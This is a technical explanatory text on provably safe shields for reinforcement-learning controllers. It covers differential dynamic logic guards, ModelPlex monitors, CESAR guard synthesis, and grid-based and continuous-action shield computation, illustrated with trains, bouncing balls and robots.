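
### Choosing any acceleration

A real train can brake gently or coast. To model this, Feng and colleagues use one more operator, u := *, which assigns an arbitrary real number to u. If the train responds exactly as commanded, their controller is

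u := * ; ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A) ; ?(x + vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/(2B) ≤ e).

An action is now a real number, and the monitor evaluates the two tests for the number that the agent has chosen. The same numbers as before show how much freedom this adds at 20 meters per second:

| Distance left | Two actions | Any acceleration from −2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | Brake | −2 only |
| 110 m | Brake | −2 to −0.98 |
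| 120 m | Brake | −2 to 0 |
| 140 m | Brake or accelerate | −2 to 1 |

With 120 meters left, the first controller allows only full braking, although the train could safely coast for another second. That controller is as permissive as possible for its two actions, but a designer can give the agent more room to improve by offering it more actions. The agent can then balance braking against other aims. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) describes this for a similar car controller, where those aims include comfort and not falling behind the car in front.

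Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, use the same test, rearranged and with a margin for errors in the measured position. The formula in both papers omits a case that the test needs at low speeds. Suppose the train moves at 0.5 meters per second with 10 centimeters left, and the agent chooses u = −1. The train stops after half a second and 12.5 centimeters, which is past e. But the test accepts the action because it gives a required distance of only 6.25 centimeters. It applies the equations for the full second, as if the train rolled backward after stopping. Whenever v + uT is negative, the shield should instead check that the stopping distance v²/(−2u) is at most e − x.

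This mistake is a good reason to prove guards safe and not only test them. Tests at ordinary speeds would never reveal it, but the uncorrected program cannot be proved safe in KeYmaera X because the formula is false.

### Learning under the monitor

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used such monitors during learning, in a method they call justified speculative control. They describe it as the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues had already proved safety during learning for finite games in 2015, so what was new was carrying over proofs about differential equations.

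The method works with any learning algorithm that chooses actions and updates itself from what it observes. At each step it does the following:

1. A second ModelPlex monitor, the model monitor, compares the last observed movement with the plant's differential equations.
2. If the movement fits the equations, the controller monitor removes every action that the controller does not allow, and the learning algorithm chooses among the rest.
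3. The agent acts, observes the new state and the reward, and updates what it has learned.

The shield is therefore a pre-shield. If the movement does not fit the model, the proof no longer applies and the method lets the agent try any action. This "speculative" part matters only when the model is wrong.

The safety theorem assumes that the formula Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)*] Safe has been proved and that the plant model includes every movement that can really follow an allowed action. Every state the agent reaches while learning is then safe, by induction over steps, because any proof of the formula contains an invariant. If no action is allowed, the mathematical model of learning ends, so the designer must prove separately that this never happens.

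Designers usually want to extract a policy at the end of training. Fulton and Platzer extend the theorem to this policy, provided that the designer supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. The fallback is presumably needed because training may never visit some states, and the learned policy's actions there would be arbitrary.

They tested the method on a simulated car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to that of the car in front. The state is the distance between the two cars and their relative speed. The car behind can widen the gap, close it or keep its relative speed. Widening the gap is always allowed, closing it has a guard much like the train's, and keeping the relative speed is allowed only when that speed is zero.

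Fulton and Platzer used Q-learning on a grid of rounded states to train one agent with the monitors and one without. They ran each learned policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. They called a run "steady" if the car neither crashed nor lost track of the car in front.

| Training steps | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
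| 1,000 | Without | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Without | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The agent with monitors never reached an unsafe state during training, and its policies never crashed afterward. The policies learned without monitors crashed from more than 80% of the starting states, and a hundred times more training barely changed this.

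The figures give less support to the shield as an aid to learning. Fulton and Platzer conclude that monitored learning was more efficient, with more steady runs and "significantly fewer fall-behind states". The monitored policies had three to seven times as many steady runs, but they fell behind more than five times as often as the unmonitored ones. In most cases where a crash was avoided, the car dropped too far back instead. Even after 100,000 steps, fewer than 4% of the monitored runs were steady. The experiment confirms the theorem in a simple setting, but neither agent learned to follow the car in front.

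### What the proof costs

A game solver enumerates states automatically, but here a person has to write the model, find an invariant and guide the proof. The train is an easy case, but for arbitrary control programs and differential equations, no algorithm can decide whether a formula of this form holds, so developers have to combine manual work with partial automation, as Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS*.

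Mitsch and Platzer give the size of the safety proofs for five models, along with the size of the monitors derived from them:

| Model | Branches in the controller | Steps in the safety proof | Operators in the controller monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 38 | 12 |
| European Train Control System | 8 | 193 | 153 |
| Speed limits for cars | 6 | 410 | 163 |
| Cruise control | 3 | 969 | 78 |
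| Robot avoiding obstacles | 3 | 3,350 | 108 |

The number of steps is only a rough guide to human effort, since the software carries out many of them automatically, but it does show that the difficulty depends more on the physics than on the number of decisions. The robot's controller has only three branches, but its differential equations have no solution that the prover can use directly, and its proof is 17 times as long as the one for the train control system. The monitors are small in every case. The newer of two versions of ModelPlex derived them in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds, without any manual steps, for the four models on which Mitsch and Platzer timed it.

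Researchers have already used dL to verify controllers for real systems, including the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, and Teuber and colleagues propose reusing these results. Others are trying to use language models to automate this work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) addresses the proofs, and *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (2025) addresses writing the equations of motion.

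The proof is the safer of the two tasks to automate, because KeYmaera X checks every step and rejects wrong proofs. But it cannot check whether the equations describe the real train. If wet rails reduce the braking rate from 2 to 1.5 meters per second squared, stopping from 20 meters per second takes 133 meters instead of 100.

A designer can allow for this by adding a bounded disturbance to the plant, as *Safe AI for CPS* does for a car. The guard must then cover the worst case both while the vehicle accelerates and while it brakes. For the train, a disturbance of up to 0.5 meters per second squared would raise the distance required for accelerating from 131 to 175 meters. The shield stays safe on wet rails but blocks many harmless actions on dry ones.

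The designer also has to write the guard, here the acceleration formula, into the controller. KeYmaera X can then check the formula, but the proof method does not produce it.

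## Computing the missing guards from a controller sketch

To write the train's controller, an engineer had to work out when accelerating is safe. Kabra and colleagues consider this the hard part. They argue that engineers are good at listing a system's possible actions and describing its physics, but that finding the exact conditions for safety takes creativity, and most first designs are wrong. Their algorithm CESAR (Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements) takes a controller with these conditions left blank and computes them.

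### Sketches and solutions

For the train, the sketch is

☐ → [(((?☐₁ ; a := −B) ∪ (?☐₂ ; a := A)) ; Plant)*] Safe.

The engineer supplies the actions, the differential equations, the time limit T between decisions, the safety condition, and assumptions about constants, such as B > 0. The first blank stands for the invariant, and the numbered blanks stand for the guards. A sketch may contain any finite number of actions.

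A solution consists of an invariant I and a guard Gᵢ for each action. As with a handwritten controller, I and the assumptions must be enough to prove the completed formula. In every state where I and the assumptions hold, at least one guard must also hold.

Finding some solution is trivial, because if the invariant I is "false", no state satisfies it and there is nothing to prove. Another useless solution has the invariant "the train stands still before e" and allows only braking. CESAR therefore ranks solutions. One solution is better than another if its invariant covers all of the other's states and more. If the invariants are equal, the solution whose guards allow more is better.

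Two solutions (I, G) and (I′, G′) can be combined, just as controllable invariants can, into one that is at least as good as both. The combined invariant is I ∨ I′, and the combined guard for action i is (I ∧ Gᵢ) ∨ (I′ ∧ G′ᵢ). Kabra and colleagues also prove that a best solution exists. Since the best guards follow from the invariant, it is enough to find the largest controllable invariant.

### The best solution as a game

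When a model has finitely many states, a computer finds this invariant by removing losing states. For a train, Kabra and colleagues describe it with a formula of differential game logic (dGL), which extends dL to two players. In this logic, α ∩ β is a choice that the controller makes, and the environment makes all the other choices. [α]P now means that the controller can choose so that P holds after α, whatever the environment does. The best solution is

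- I = [((act₁ ∩ … ∩ actₙ) ; Plant)*] Safe
- Gᵢ = [actᵢ ; Plant] I

The first formula describes all states from which a perfect controller can keep the system safe forever when the environment chooses how long each round lasts, up to T. The second describes the states in which action i always leads back to such a state.

A shield cannot use these formulas directly. To check whether I holds in the current state, it would have to solve a game of unlimited length over real numbers before the next decision, and no algorithm can do this for every dGL formula. CESAR therefore looks for formulas that contain only arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", which a computer can evaluate quickly. The best solution may not be expressible as such a formula, so CESAR approximates it from the inside by restricting the controller's options until the game is simple enough to solve. A controller that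 can win with fewer options can also win with all of them, so every state that CESAR finds this way is controllable.

### Deriving the train's guards

CESAR first restricts the controller to a single fallback action that it chooses at the start and keeps forever. Braking repeatedly for up to T seconds at a time has the same effect as braking once for an unlimited time, so CESAR can drop the loop from the formula. This step is valid only for actions that have no further effect when repeated, such as assigning a constant to the acceleration.

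For the train, CESAR solves the differential equations for braking. After t seconds, the train's speed is v − Bt and its position is x + vt − Bt²/2. Kabra and colleagues require the train to stay strictly before e, so the condition is

for all t ≥ 0: if v − Bt ≥ 0, then x + vt − Bt²/2 < e.

The game is gone, but a shield cannot check infinitely many values of t. CESAR removes them by quantifier elimination, which turns a formula with "for all" or "there exists" into an equivalent formula without them. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Macaulay2* (2025) illustrates this with the quadratic equation. If a is not zero, "there exists an x with ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4ac ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. For the train, the furthest position is the one at t = v/B, when the train stops. The result is

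x + v²/(2B) < e,

the braking invariant. Accelerating forever adds no further states, since a train that does so passes e sooner or later.

To find the guard for accelerating, CESAR asks from which states the train is certain to remain in this invariant while it accelerates for up to T seconds:

for all t from 0 to T: x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B) < e.

The left side grows with t, so the worst case is t = T, and quantifier elimination gives

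x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) < e.

Apart from the strict inequality, this is the guard from the handwritten controller. The guard for braking comes out as "true".

### When one fallback action is not enough

Braking forever is the best fallback for the train, but some systems stay safe only if the controller changes its action at the right moment. Kabra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of width 2R. The corridor has a dead end on the left, and a side passage, also 2R wide, leads down before the dead end. The robot can go left or down at constant speed V and cannot stop. Going down forever is safe in the side passage, so with a single fallback action CESAR identifies only the passage as safe. To stay safe, a robot farther to the right has to go left first and then turn down.

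CESAR therefore lets the fallback controller take a limited number of turns before it settles on one action forever. In each turn, the controller picks an action and a minimum time θ to wait before deciding again. The environment controls the exact timing, so the next decision comes at some point between θ and θ + T. If Iₙ is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe with n turns, Iₙ₊₁ consists of Iₙ and all states from which one more turn leads safely into Iₙ.

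Suppose R = 1 meter, V = 1 meter per second and T = 1 second, and x = 0 is the middle of the side passage, which extends from −1 to 1. A robot at x = 5 can go left with θ = 4.5. It will decide again between x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, which is inside the passage, and can then go down. But if T is 3 seconds, the robot may travel 3 meters between decisions, which is more than the passage's 2-meter width. From x = 1.5 it might not decide again until x = −1.5, in the dead end, where both actions lead into a wall.

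The corridor to the right of the passage is therefore controllable only if VT < 2R. CESAR finds this condition and includes it in the invariant. It allows the robot to go left if x > −R + VT. With T = 1, this means x > 0, so the robot must turn down by the middle of the passage.

A second turn adds no states to the region, and Kabra and colleagues prove that in this case further turns do not help either. CESAR does not cover systems that need infinitely many turns, such as a car that has to circle a race track at constant speed. Kabra and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that a fallback controller normally only has to bring the system to a safe stop.

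### Testing whether the solution is the best one

An invariant is optimal, meaning the largest possible, if the environment can force a violation from every state outside it. CESAR tests for this by collecting states from which the environment can force a violation and checking whether these states and the invariant together include every state.

The simplest way to collect such states is to start with the unsafe ones and repeatedly add those from which the environment can reach the set in one round. For the train, this never finishes, because a train that is much too fast may still be any number of rounds away from e. Kabra and colleagues solve this by running two copies of the model side by side, one that may only brake and one that may do anything. If they can prove that the braking copy always remains at least as safe by some measure, the test needs to consider only braking. If a train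 cannot stop before e by braking, accelerating won't help, so the braking invariant is optimal.

CESAR labels each solution as optimal, as the best for fallbacks with a given number of switches or with any finite number, or as only safe, depending on what has been established. If CESAR had to approximate a formula, it also checks that some action is always allowed.

### Eight benchmarks

Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems, using a laptop:

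| Problem | Task | Synthesis | Proof check | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Stay before e | 14 s | 9 s | Yes |
| Sled | Swerve left or right around a wall | 20 s | 8 s | Yes |
| Intersection | Cross before the light turns red, or stop before the intersection | 49 s | 44 s | Yes |
| Parachute | Keep the falling speed below a limit | 46 s | 8 s | No |
| Curvebot | Steer a car around an obstacle | 26 s | 9 s | No |
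| Coolant | Absorb enough heat without discharging too much water | 49 s | 20 s | Yes |
| Corridor | Turn into the side passage | 20 s | 8 s | Yes |
| Power station | Deliver a quota of energy in time without running out | 26 s | 17 s | Yes |

KeYmaera X proved all eight solutions correct. The synthesis was automatic, but Kabra and colleagues carried out the optimality tests by hand.

The coolant system, the corridor and the power station need a fallback that switches actions. The power station's fallback must be able to switch twice, because it may have to store energy, then deliver the quota, then store energy again, which is the only action it can continue forever.

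The solutions keep constants such as A, B and T as symbols, so one run of CESAR covers every train that fits the model. Numerical methods for computing shields would have to treat each constant as an extra dimension, and they cannot handle an infinitely long corridor.

Kabra and colleagues leave training a learning agent with these guards to future work. The guards have the form that Fulton and Platzer's method requires, so its proof of safety during learning carries over. The reward an agent gains with an optimal solution has not been compared with the reward it gains with a merely safe one.

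### Opponents and goals

In CESAR's sketches, the environment controls only when each round ends, and the only aim is safety. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to any game that dGL can express. The environment may include opponents, such as another driver, and the controller may have to reach a goal as well as avoid danger.

For such games, one invariant and a list of guards are not enough, because the controller may have to make several kinds of decisions within one round. Kabra and colleagues instead attach a formula to every part of the program. If the formula is true when play reaches that part, the controller can still win the rest of the game. They call this collection of formulas a subvalue map. It is like a value function in reinforcement learning, except that it records only whether the controller is known to be able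 to win.

They illustrate this with a small game in which the controller must keep x positive at the end of every round. In each round it has two options. It can add a to v as many times as it likes, or it can subtract 1 from v and then give a any new value. Afterward, x changes at rate v for as long as the environment wants. The algorithm works out the formulas backward:

| Point in the round | Formula |
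|---|---|
| Before x changes | x > 0 and v ≥ 0 |
| Before the first option | x > 0, and v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |
| Before the second option | x > 0 and v ≥ 1 |
| Before the choice between them | x > 0, and v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |

If v were negative before x changes, the environment could wait until x was no longer positive. If a is positive, the first option can make a negative v positive by adding a enough times. The second option lowers v by 1, so v must be at least 1 beforehand.

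A subvalue map defines a nondeterministic controller that may make any choice after which the next part of the program starts in a state where that part's formula is true. With x = 1, v = 0.5 and a = 1, the controller may take only the first option, but if v is 3 instead, it may take either.

The map must also ensure that the controller never gets stuck, which is harder when the controller has a goal. Suppose it must bring a number up to at least 0 and may add or subtract 1 any number of times. A map that forbids adding in every state would pass a naive check, because after any subtraction the controller could still win the original game by adding. But a controller that obeys the map can only subtract, so it never reaches the goal. Kabra and colleagues therefore require that from every allowed state the controller can finish in finitely many steps while obeying the map. They call maps that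 meet this and similar conditions inductive.

Even an inductive map does not guarantee that the controller will finish. In the same game, a map that allows both adding and subtracting is inductive, but a controller could subtract forever. Wen and colleagues found the same difficulty with "eventually" in finite games. In the conference version of the paper, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) therefore promise only that a player who follows the policy "will not lose".

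The algorithm computes a map by working backward from the end of the program. It can calculate the formulas for assignments, choices and simple differential equations directly. For a loop, it guesses an invariant, computes the formulas inside the loop and then checks whether they fit the guess. It often finds the guess by solving an easier game. In the example, it replaces "add a to v any number of times" with "pick a number n ≥ 0 and add n·a to v". A wrong guess fails the check, so it wastes time but never makes the result unsafe.

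Kabra and colleagues tested the new tool on five problems that CESAR cannot solve:

| Problem | What CESAR's sketches do not cover | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train | The controller decides when to act next | 23 s |
| Endless track | The vehicle must turn infinitely often | 233 s |
| Surgical robot | The robot can damp the surgeon's movements by any factor | 168 s |
| Highway | The car in front may brake at any time | 91 s |
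| Robot with a target | The robot must reach a region and avoid the walls | 21 s |

On CESAR's own eight problems, the new tool took 12 to 311 seconds, and CESAR took almost exactly as long in the same comparison.

A third test used 25 randomly generated courses on which a quadcopter had to avoid obstacles and reach a safe area. The new tool solved 17 of them, including two with no obstacles, and timed out after 20 minutes on the other eight. NYCS, an older tool for hybrid games, solved all 25, but it needs a numeric value for every constant, so it could not solve the five problems above or CESAR's eight.

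In the highway example, the guards depend strongly on details of the plant. The computed region contains only states in which the controlled car is behind the other car and no faster. The shield would therefore never let the controlled car gain on the other car, even from a kilometer away. The region is this restrictive because the model has no condition that stops the cars from rolling backward. The car in front can brake to a standstill and then keep accelerating in reverse, so a faster car behind it may eventually collide with it from any distance. Adding v ≥ 0, as in the train's plant, would prevent the cars from reversing.

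### The price of exact formulas

Most of the computing time goes into quantifier elimination. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1940s that quantifiers can always be eliminated from formulas about real numbers built from polynomials. But according to *Pseudo-Complex Quantifier Elimination* (2026), the length of the resulting formula can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the original, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 65,000 for n = 4, four billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6.

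Faster algorithms exist in theory for formulas that, like the train's, switch only a few times between "for all" and "there exists". But the usual general-purpose method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes doubly exponential time in the total number of variables, whether or not they are quantified. The guard for accelerating already involves seven variables: x, v, e, A, B, T and t. Keeping the constants as symbols therefore makes the solutions more general but slower to compute. *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2024) compares this doubly exponential growth to a wall that decades of improvements have pushed back but not removed.

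CESAR keeps the formulas short by simplifying them at every stage. For Curvebot, the first invariant it derived contained about 30 comparisons, although it only meant that the car is not at the obstacle. CESAR solved the problem in 26 seconds with simplification, but had not finished after 20 minutes without it.

Another obstacle is that many differential equations have no polynomial solution. The speed of a falling parachutist, for example, involves a hyperbolic tangent, and quantifier elimination may never finish on such formulas. In these cases, CESAR uses a program called Pegasus to look for differential invariants, conditions that stay true during the motion and that a computer can verify without solving the equations. For the parachutist, it finds that a speed that starts below terminal speed, where air resistance balances gravity, stays below it.

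The resulting guards are safe but far from permissive. Suppose the terminal speed is 50 meters per second in free fall and 5 with an open parachute, and the speed limit is 8. CESAR's guard for waiting requires the terminal speed in free fall to be below the limit, so the parachutist may never wait. The guard for opening the parachute requires a current speed of at most 5. A parachutist falling at 6 meters per second is therefore outside the invariant, although opening the parachute would slow the fall and keep the speed below the limit. An optimal shield would allow free fall until the speed approached 8.

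Language models can now supply some of the guesses that these methods need. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes formulas for a subvalue map when direct calculation is too hard, and KeYmaera X or another automatic prover checks them. The test had five problems with difficult dynamics, including a chemical reaction and a train with air brakes. The 2025 tool solved none, while the new one solved four, each for less than six dollars and in less than 45 minutes. On the fifth, a cooling system for a nuclear power plant, the new tool used up its ten-dollar budget without finding a solution.

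These solutions are not necessarily permissive, because the user describes in words which solution the program should find. In one problem, a forest department can release predators and prey and must keep both populations above a minimum. The user asked for a solution that reaches equilibrium as soon as possible, and the program found one that prescribes the exact number of animals to release each time. This solution is provably correct but leaves a learning agent nothing to choose.

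## A bouncing ball: guards computed on a grid of states

Symbolic methods need differential equations that a prover can handle. When the equations are too hard, the guards can be overcautious, as CESAR's are for the parachutist. A numerical method needs only a simulator. It divides the state space into small cells, treats each cell as one state of a finite game, and stores the allowed actions for each cell in a table.

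Brorholt and colleagues developed such a method in 2023 for systems that combine differential equations, sudden jumps and chance. Their main example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The state is the ball's height p in meters and its velocity v in meters per second, positive when the ball rises. In the air, p′ = v and v′ = −9.81. At each bounce the ball keeps a random share of its speed, between 85% and 97%.

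Every 0.1 seconds the player may hit the ball downward, but a hit has no effect when the ball is below 4 meters. If the ball is falling at up to 4 meters per second, a hit sets its velocity to −4. If it is rising, the new velocity is a random value between −v − 4 and −0.9v − 4. The ball is dead once it is within a centimeter of the ground and moving at 1 meter per second or less. Each hit adds a penalty of 1, so the player should hit as rarely as possible.

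The guards have to account for what happens well after each action. A ball that falls from 5 meters without a hit may rise to only 0.85² × 5 = 3.6 meters after the bounce, which is too low for the player to hit it. Every later bounce is lower still, so the ball will eventually stop bouncing whatever the player does.

### From cells to guards

The computation has four steps:

1. Divide the plane of heights and velocities into square cells of width γ.
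2. For each cell and each action, find all the cells in which the ball may be 0.1 seconds later.
3. Solve the resulting game by removing losing cells, as for the two robots.
4. Allow an action in a cell if every cell it may lead to is in the winning region.

At each decision, the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state. If step 2 has found every reachable cell, the guards are safe for the ball as well as the game.

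One cell covers heights from 5.00 to 5.02 meters and velocities from 3.00 to 3.02 m/s. If the player does not hit a ball in this cell, it will be between 5.251 and 5.273 meters high after 0.1 seconds, with a velocity between 2.019 and 2.039 m/s. This range overlaps four cells, and in the game the environment may pick any of them. The next step may then start from any point in the new cell. The game therefore includes runs that no real ball could follow, which makes the guards more cautious than necessary.

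This can make a grid useless. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles an obstacle and never touches it. On a grid with cells one unit wide, the point can appear to drift inward from cell to cell, and the solver removes every cell. Smaller cells reduce the problem but increase the computation. For the ball, the 2023 experiments used 900,000 cells of width 0.02 or 3.6 million of width 0.01. In most of these cells, the solution either allows both actions or marks the cell as lost, and it forces a hit only in a small area.

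### Simulations instead of exact reachability

Finding the reachable cells is the hard part. One cell can lead to another if some height and velocity in the first, combined with some moment of impact and damping factor, take the ball into the second. This has to be checked for every cell and every action. Quantifier elimination can do the check for the ball, but it can be very slow. If the dynamics involve functions such as sines, no algorithm can do it in general.

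A safe alternative is to compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state. Brorholt and colleagues tried this with the program JuliaReach, which took 41 hours for the ball. When they doubled the program's time step, the computation took 24.5 hours and produced a game in which the initial state was wrongly marked as lost. With cells of width 0.02, the method could not show that any safe strategy existed.

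The paper's own method picks n evenly spaced values in each dimension of a cell, which gives n² starting states for the ball. It simulates 0.1 seconds from each state and records the cell where the ball ends up. It either samples random quantities as further dimensions or fixes them at their worst value, such as the strongest damping.

Simulations can miss reachable cells. If the player hits a ball rising at 3 meters per second, its new velocity may lie anywhere between −7 and −6.7, a range that covers 15 cells of width 0.02. Four samples from that range can land in at most four of those cells. If one of the missed cells is losing, the shield may allow an action it should block. Often the omission is harmless, because the neighboring cells lead to the same guard.

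*Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), a survey, describes sampling as a simple and scalable way to estimate reachable sets, often with a parameter that sets how conservative the estimate is. The method for the ball adds no margin to its estimate and relies on having enough samples. In a test with 100 million random steps, sampling three values per dimension was enough to predict more than 99% of the transitions on all grids with cells up to one unit wide.

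To test the shields, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent choose random actions under each shield for a million episodes. They used a random agent because a trained one may rarely attempt anything unsafe.

| Cell width | Values per dimension | Time to compute the shield | Unsafe run found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | Yes |
| 0.02 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | No |
| 0.02 | 16 | 11 min | No |
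| 0.01 | 2 | 17 min | No |
| 0.01 | 4 | 19 min | No |
| 0.01 | 16 | 57 min | No |

After a million episodes without a failure, we can be 99% confident that at most about five in a million episodes are unsafe. This guarantee is weaker than the one from the induction, because it allows for those few failures and applies only to the random agent, whereas the induction covers every policy that obeys the guards. If the table wrongly allows an action that happens to save a hit, a learning agent might use it far more often than a random agent would.

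### Three industrial-style problems

The same method worked on three larger problems without any hand-designed strategy:

| System | What the shield must ensure | Cells | Time with 2 to 4 values per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | No collision with the car in front | 1.5 million | 13 to 36 min |
| Voltage converter | Output within 0.5 volts of 15 volts | 7.0 million | 16 min to 1 h 19 min |
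| Oil pump | Oil volume between two limits | 1.1 million | 32 min to 5 h 23 min |

None of these shields allowed an unsafe run in the tests. But a shield may pass the tests even if the game used to compute it is missing transitions, as happened with the converter. On a coarser grid, simulations with two values per dimension produced a shield that also passed. Simulations with three or four values revealed transitions that the sparser ones had missed. With these included, the solver found that the initial state was losing, so the first shield had existed only because of the missing transitions.

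Brorholt and colleagues also compared agents that trained under the shield with agents that received it only after training. In the cruise-control problem, where the car should follow the car in front as closely as possible, the agent trained under the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the agent shielded only after training. The shield had to correct the second agent 13.5 times on average. Such an agent may have learned a strategy that depends on actions the shield blocks. When a correction left several actions open, choosing the lowest-cost one reduced the cost by only 5%.

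### Fewer cells through better coordinates

The grid needs so many cells because the ball follows a curved path through the plane of heights and velocities, while the cells have straight sides. The 2024 paper avoids this by using a grid of energies and velocities instead. While the ball is in the air, its energy per kilogram, E = 9.81p + v²/2, stays constant. At 5 meters and a velocity of 3, E is 53.55. After 0.1 seconds, the ball is at 5.25 meters with a velocity of 2.02, and E is still 53.55. A ball in flight stays in the same row of the new grid, and only hits and bounces can move it to another.

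The simulator still uses height, so for each sampled state the algorithm computes the height from p = (E − v²/2)/9.81, simulates one step and converts the result back to energy and velocity. Brorholt and colleagues prove that guards computed this way are also safe in the original coordinates, again provided that the algorithm finds every reachable cell.

The new grid has 650 cells instead of 520,000, and computing the shield takes 1.3 seconds. The method is probably about a hundred times faster than in 2023, when a grid with 900,000 cells took just over two minutes. The paper's own comparison implies a speedup of nearly a thousand times because it uses the 2023 time for 3.6 million cells, which was 19 minutes.

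Not every change of coordinates helps. With energy and height as the ball's coordinates, the solver marks every cell as unsafe, because a rising ball and a falling ball can have the same coordinates. But for a satellite that must avoid obstacles while circling a center, using angle and distance from the center reduced the grid from 176,400 to 27,300 cells and the computation time from 161 to 10 seconds. The shield also became less restrictive around the central obstacle, and a learning agent's reward for reaching targets rose from 0.79 to 1.50.

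Both examples depend on knowing some physics. For a pole balancing on a cart, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no suitable conserved quantity, so they ran three rounds of removal on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the resulting boundary, and used the distance from that curve as a coordinate. This reduced the grid from 900 to 400 cells.

### Tools that compute and compress shields

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that implements the method in UPPAAL, modeling software from Aalborg University. The user supplies a model, a safety rule, and the range and number of cells for each variable that matters to safety. The tool then computes the shield, and UPPAAL can train an agent under it.

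The 2023 method covered the range of random outcomes evenly, which required manual work for each model. The tool automates this step by letting the simulator draw outcomes at random and repeating each simulation a chosen number of times, so it may miss rare outcomes. In tests on four models, none of the 10,000 runs per model was unsafe. With 99% confidence, the rate of unsafe runs for each model is therefore at most about 5 in 10,000.

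A table with a million entries is also too large for many embedded devices. A second algorithm merges neighboring cells into rectangles if they allow the same actions, which leaves the guards unchanged. It stores the rectangles as a decision tree, a series of comparisons such as "is v below 2?". For the ball, it took 53 seconds to reduce 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 rectangles. With energy as a coordinate, it reduced 1,300 cells to 79 rectangles.

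Methods that learn from data also use grids. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) computes sets of states in which the system stays with a guaranteed probability. This method, too, is limited to a finite number of actions and, where states are continuous, to few dimensions. The paper suggests that the method could handle continuous actions by using optimization to find a safe action instead of trying each one.

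### When the action is a number

A robot that can turn by any angle has infinitely many actions, so a solver cannot check them one by one. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the guards as rules about sensor readings and actions. At each step, the shield inserts the current readings into these rules and checks the agent's action against them. If the action breaks a rule, the shield looks for an action that obeys every rule, preferably the one closest to the agent's choice.

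This works only if such an action always exists, a property called realizability. The sensor readings and the shield's memory count as the environment's moves, and the action is the system's move. The rules are realizable if the system can always respond to the environment's moves without breaking them. Realizability is the requirement that some action is always allowed, extended to rules about continuous quantities.

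Kim and colleagues consider an agent on a line at a position x between 0 and 1. Its action a, between −1 and 1, takes it to x + a, which must not be negative, so the rule is a ≥ −x. This rule is realizable because a = 0 always satisfies it. If the motor could produce only actions between −1 and −0.5, the rule would not be realizable, since at x = 0.2 every action would take the agent below zero.

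A computer cannot check every number, but it can often reduce the question to a finite game. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, show how to do this for LTL rules that contain comparisons between numbers. In their example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the system answers with a whole number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, the current y must be at most x. The check has three steps:

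1. Replace the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x with true-or-false variables.
2. Sort the values of x by the combinations of true and false that the system can still produce. This gives three groups: x ≤ 8, x = 9 and x ≥ 10. For example, y can be above x without being above 9 if x is 8, but not if x is 9.
3. Solve the finite game in which the environment picks a group and the system picks a combination.

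The system wins this game, for instance by always answering 10. Suppose x was 5 at the last step and is now 10, and the agent proposes 11. The rules require y to be above 9 and at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10. In larger problems, a solver for arithmetic formulas finds a number that fits an allowed combination, and the designer can set it to prefer the number closest to the agent's proposal.

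If a rule refers to earlier numerical values, such as the robot's last position, the check may never finish. Kim and colleagues prove that it always finishes if the current values and the action determine the next values that the rules mention. This excludes random dynamics like the ball's bounce. The proof also requires that the rules refer to a finite number of regions and a limited time span.

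### A robot that must not hit anything or go in circles

One test of the shield used a simulated robot that has to reach a target in an unknown room. The robot measures distances with 23 laser beams and chooses how far to turn and how far to move. One rule forbids turning right if any beam measures less than a threshold calculated for that beam. Another limits forward movement to the free distance in front of the robot.

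These rules alone can leave the robot moving back and forth in front of an obstacle. Kim and colleagues therefore had the shield store the last few positions and actions, rounded to a grid, and block the robot from repeating any of those actions in the same place. But this may eventually block every action the collision rules permit.

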